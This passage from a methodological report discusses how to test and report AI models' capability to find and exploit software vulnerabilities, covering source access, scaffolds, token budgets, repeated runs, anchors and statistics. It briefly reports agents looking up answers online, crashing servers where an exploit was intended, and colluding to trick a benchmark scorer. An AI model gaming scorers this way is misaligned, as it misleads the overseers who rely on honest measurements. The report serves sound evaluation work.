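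Comparing models from the same developers reverses the headline result for exploits. Two successes were lost because OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex refused the tasks, and another because Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed a task that Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed with a researcher's help. Forescout saw agents abandon their plan after small errors in a command, which a person might have corrected. Building an exploit alone is harder than building one with help, so these results don't show that models got worse. Forescout could measure the change by running the 2025 models as agents.

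### RAND's participants and agents

In a similar comparison, the research institute RAND gave 157 participants a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use AI models as chatbots. Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges.

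In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The participants had up to eight hours, while the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

This is strong evidence that a beginner could do more with the tools of April 2026 than with the chatbots of 2025, but much weaker evidence of how far the models themselves had improved. Participants using a chatbot had to understand its advice, type the commands and report what happened, while Claude Code did all of that itself. The chatbots also refused requests from half of the participants with AI access.

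Agents using 2025 models could already do far more than the trial suggests. Peters describes Anthropic's report that a state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets in 2025. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Those attackers may have been far more skilled than RAND's participants, so their success doesn't show how a beginner would have done with the same agent. Running Claude Code with Opus 4.1, one of the models in the trial, on RAND's challenges would be a more direct test.

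Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that has not cleaned up after an attack realistically faces this risk, but the earlier progress makes the second model look faster than it would have been on a fresh system.

### Cybench scores from different reports

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Many of the scores come from developers' system cards, which cover only some of Cybench's 40 tasks. The 82% matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 on its own subset of the tasks.

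The missing tasks can't explain most of the rise. Even if the subset had only 30 tasks and Opus 4.5 would have failed the other ten, its score on all 40 would be about 62%. Smaller differences are less reliable, since two models a few points apart may have faced different tasks.

Training data could also have made the trend steeper, since newer models have had more opportunity to learn the solutions to Cybench's public problems. Irregular's chart uses lower scores for some older models to correct for this. If the newer scores need a similar correction, the true rise is smaller than the chart shows.

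Irregular's private tasks avoid much of that risk, and they stayed the same throughout. On the hardest ones, the average success rate of leading models was near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. However, Irregular changed its scaffolds over the same period, and it credits the increase to better reasoning, training data and tools together. The rise therefore reflects improvement in the best available systems and does not isolate the models' contribution.

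## How to fix and report the conditions

Before a test, testers have to choose the information condition, the tools and the budget. The right choices depend on whether they want to know the most a model could do, what a particular attacker could do with it, or whether it is better than another model.

### Three aims

A tester who wants to measure the most a model can do should supply source code, the best available tools and a large budget. Developers usually decide whether to release a model before they know how attackers will use it, and attackers then have months to improve their scaffolds. A test that underestimates the model could lead its developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. AISI prioritizes avoiding such underestimates and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

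A company defending its own systems may care more about realism, because it needs to know what its likely attackers could do with the information, tools and money they have. A model that easily finds bugs in source code may pose little threat to a web service whose code is secret, so planning for what the model can do under the best conditions could lead the company to spend its security budget in the wrong place. Some realistic tests use real products. In one challenge from Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information on a mobile device.

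Someone measuring progress needs to use the same settings every time so that only the model changes. Modest settings make the test cheaper to repeat and leave some tasks that strong models still fail, which is one reason AISI keeps its token cap.

| Condition | Ceiling | Realism | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Always | Only if the attacker would have it | The same every time |
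| Tools | The best scaffold for each model | What the attacker could get | One fixed scaffold |
| Budget | Raised until the score levels off | What the attacker could afford | One fixed range |
| Safety filters | Off | On, unless the attacker could avoid them | The same every time |

These aims conflict most over time. The best scaffold may change every few months, so ceiling scores from different years are hard to compare. Realistic settings change too, as attackers get better tools. Scores from fixed settings stay comparable, but the settings gradually stop resembling anything an attacker would use. The aims can also conflict within a single test. For example, a ceiling test of a commercial program includes source code that most attackers don't have.

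### Choosing each condition

A realistic test of attacks should give the AI the source access an attacker would have for that target. Attackers can download the code of open-source software, but they usually have only the binary of a commercial program and neither source nor binary for a web service. At the dental clinic, a realistic attacker might be a patient with one login. The organisation that writes the software has the source in each case, so a test of how much AI could help defenders should include it.

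Testers should report the zero-day setting separately from any setting with hints, because an average of the two mostly reflects how many tasks came with a description. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, finds that nearly every member treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign. Separate scores therefore matter for safety decisions, since a score from tasks with descriptions can't show whether a model can find such exploits without hints.

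To control for differences in tools, testers should run every model in one common scaffold. If the budget allows, they should also run each model in its own best scaffold. The common scaffold must leave the important decisions to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the scaffold fixed so many decisions that seven models submitted identical answers.

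To find the best scaffold fairly, testers should give each model the same amount of tuning, using tasks that don't count toward the final score. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 targets, that would leave only 20 to 30 for the comparison, so testers with a small benchmark should tune on tasks from outside it.

Testers should publish the whole curve of success against budget instead of the score at one budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, while results at small budgets show what people with little money could do. If testers can't publish the curve, they should give scores at several budgets and say whether the score was still rising at the cap.

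Reports need to fully describe the success check and the number of attempts. "Five attempts" could mean five separate runs or five submissions within one run, and the final score could be the average or the best. On five tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit again within the same run raised scores by 6 to 17 points.

A success check can also pass an agent that didn't solve the task as intended. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found models looking up solutions to hacking tasks online. Other models crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR (August 2026) found agents working together to trick ExploitGym's scorer. Testers should therefore read the logs to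 confirm that agents used only the information they were given.

### A worked design

Suppose a tester wants to know whether model X or model Y is better at finding unknown bugs, and whether the answer depends on source access. The tester collects 100 programs with undisclosed bugs. In every run, the agent gets the program's binary and a running copy, and in half of the runs it also gets the source code. Both models use the same scaffold, with no hints, no internet access and safety filters off.

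Each run has a cap of 50 million tokens, and the tester records the scores at 2.5 million, 10 million and 50 million. Two models, two levels of access, 100 targets and five repeats make 2,000 runs. Running each budget separately would take 6,000. Agents may behave differently if they know they have a lower limit, so the tester could compare the scores recorded partway through the long runs with those from 400 short runs on 20 of the targets.

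Repeated runs help because agents often succeed in one run and fail in the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends several runs per task and uses five in its own research. It points out that the same average can hide an important difference between two models, because one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably.

The tester can estimate the precision in advance. The standard error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance, is

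√((σ² + k·v/r) / n)

Here n is the number of targets, r is the number of repeats, and v is the variance of a single run's outcome on a given target. The number of scores in the comparison, k, is two for the gap between the models and four for the interaction, which is the change in that gap when the agents get the source. The spread of the true gap, or of its change, across targets is σ.

Suppose v is 0.10, and σ is 25 points for the gap and 30 points for the interaction. A small pilot would give better values. The 95% margins of error are then:

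| Targets | Repeats | Total runs | Cost at $10 per run | Margin for the gap | Margin for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 400 | $4,000 | ±10.0 points | ±13.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2,000 | $20,000 | ±6.3 points | ±8.1 points |
| 100 | 20 | 8,000 | $80,000 | ±5.3 points | ±6.5 points |
| 400 | 5 | 8,000 | $80,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.0 points |

Going from one repeat to five makes a large difference. After that, new targets are a better use of money than more repeats. With 100 targets and five repeats, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 9 points or an interaction of about 12 points.

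The invented results below show how the tests work:

| Budget | X, no source | Y, no source | X, source | Y, source | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 12% | 10% | 25% | 24% | 1 point |
| 10 million | 20% | 14% | 36% | 36% | 6 points |
| 50 million | 30% | 18% | 45% | 46% | 13 points |

To test the gap, the tester subtracts Y's success rate from X's on each target, averages the 100 differences, and divides that average by its standard error. The result is the t statistic for a paired t-test. At 50 million tokens without source, the gap is 12 points with a standard error of 3.2, which puts it 3.7 standard errors from zero and makes it very unlikely to be luck. With source, the gap is 1 point in Y's favour and could easily be luck.

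Pairing reduces the margin of error because both models attempt the same easy and hard targets. If each model had its own random set of 100 targets and the average success rate were around 30%, the margin for the gap between them would grow from about 6 points to about 10. With only one run per target, McNemar's test would replace the t-test, using only the targets where one model succeeded and the other failed.

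To test the interaction, the tester calculates the gap on each target without source, subtracts the gap with source, and runs the same t-test on those 100 differences. At 50 million tokens the average difference is 13 points, or 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that source access helps Y more. At 2.5 million tokens it is 1 point, so a tester with that budget would have missed the interaction.

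A gap in percentage points can also shrink because of a ceiling, so the tester should repeat the analysis on another scale. In this example, source access roughly doubles X's odds of success and nearly quadruples Y's, which a ceiling would not explain. A fuller analysis would fit

log-odds of success = target + β·model + γ·source + δ·(model × source)

where each target has its own difficulty and δ measures the interaction. CAISI has helped produce a guide to this kind of model, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces. Using 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that the method measured uncertainty more efficiently than approaches without regression.

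The tester should choose the main test before seeing the results. The table allows six comparisons between the models and three tests of the interaction. If all nine were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would look significant at the 5% level 37% of the time. The tests share the same runs, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

The $20,000 cost assumes AISI's average of about $10 per run. At $21.76 per run, the average for Claude Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym, the total would be about $43,500. Adding each model's best scaffold would double the number of runs, and adding a one-day setting would double it again.

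### Changing conditions without breaking a trend

When AI testers change the settings, they can rerun older models, known as anchors, under the new settings to work out how the old and new scores correspond. Exam boards can do something similar when they replace a test, by keeping some old questions in the new version or giving both versions to the same students.

Suppose a laboratory adds a debugger to its scaffold:

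| Model | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A, oldest | 20% | 26% |
| B | 35% | 47% |
| C | 50% | 68% |
| D, newest | Not tested | 80% |

A chart that put D's 80% next to C's old score of 50% would show a rise of 30 points. When both models use the new scaffold, the rise is 12 points. The laboratory can't correct the old scores by adding a constant, because the debugger added 6 points for A and 18 for C. The three anchors lie on a straight line, and extending it puts D at about 59% with the old scaffold, but that figure is a guess because D is stronger than any of the anchors. Running D with the old scaffold would measure that score directly.

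Some changes to test conditions don't require rerunning earlier tests. If testers published success rates across the full range of token budgets, results from a 2.5-million-token cap can still be compared with the 2.5-million-token point on a curve that extends to 50 million. If they kept everything the agents submitted, they can apply a new success check to old attempts, provided the agents didn't use feedback from the old check. Changes to source access, hints or tools require reruns.

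*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends checking a benchmark for shortcuts again whenever its tasks, scaffold or scoring change, because a new shortcut could look like progress. NAAIMES also recommends version numbers that distinguish a change in the test's design from a minor fix, so that readers know not to combine scores from before and after a design change.

Rerunning older models as anchors adds to the cost. With three models, five repeats and 100 targets, each new condition takes 1,500 runs, or about $15,000 at $10 per run. A laboratory could use fewer targets, as long as they cover the full range of difficulty.

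Companies also withdraw old models, which makes reruns impossible. Open-weight models are safer reference points because testers can keep a copy. But according to NAAIMES, providers may run the same model in compressed form or with a shorter memory, so testers also need to keep the serving set-up fixed. For models that only their developers can run, testers should test them under a wide range of conditions while they still have access.

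Refusals can make a model useless as an anchor even when it is still available. In Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using a tool and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and succeeded in the other 11. Its overall score of 9.4% is a very poor measure of its skill, but the 100% it would score with refusals excluded would be misleading too, since the tasks it didn't refuse may have been unusually easy.

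Testers can show how much refusals matter by giving a range. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77 of the 117 attempts and refused 39. Without refusals, it would have scored between 65.8% (if it had failed all 39) and 99.1% (if it had succeeded in all 39). Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing scores from both before and after they add safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often test models at both stages.

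### What official guidance covers

AISI asks testers to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It also recommends watching the success curve to judge whether the budget is large enough. Its advice on budgets doesn't discuss source access or hints.

CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out the guidance's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice because models can look up answers. Princeton University's comment describes advice on repeated trials, results for individual tasks and the release of transcripts.

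The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's coverage of scaffolds, budgets and stopping rules, but points out that the draft gives no advice on how often to repeat a test or how to handle changes over time. Testers therefore have to devise their own way to compare results over time. Neither comment mentions a rule on source access or hints.

In August 2026 NIST released another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a method for organisations to build their own tests. Such tests may be more realistic, but they are harder to compare across organisations.

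The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare because developers use different tools and elicitation methods, but its report sets no rule on source access, hints or token budgets. Members' safety thresholds leave a similar gap. OpenAI's highest threshold, for example, covers a model with tools that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. As the Forum quotes it, the threshold doesn't specify whether the model has the source code. Testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model had crossed it if only some of them provided the source.

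NAAIMES comes closest to an international standard, and it asks testers to record model versions, settings, safeguards and full logs. It formally excludes tests of agents but says that many of its practices apply to them. It also notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires tests to be reproducible and valid outside the laboratory.

### A reporting checklist

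The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes, covers the validity of the tasks, the validity of the scoring and the quality of the report. For vulnerability tests, readers also need the details in the table below, which uses the worked design as an example:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Comparing two models |
| Targets | 100 programs, one known but unpublished bug in each |
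| Information | Binary and running copy; source code in half of the runs; no hints; no internet |
| Models | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting and dates of the runs |
| Tools | One common scaffold, with its version and full prompt |
| Safety filters | Off, with the number of refusals for each model |
| Budget | 50 million tokens, including all text read, written and used for reasoning; full success curve; time and cost of each run |
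| Attempts | Five runs per target and condition, one submission each, averaged |
| Success check | The input crashes the original program but not the patched one; other real bugs counted separately |
| Feedback | The agent sees crashes but not the final score |
| Uncertainty | 95% margins for each gap and for the interaction |
| Changes since the last test | New settings, and the anchor models rerun under them |
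| Data | The result of every run, with logs for outside researchers to check |
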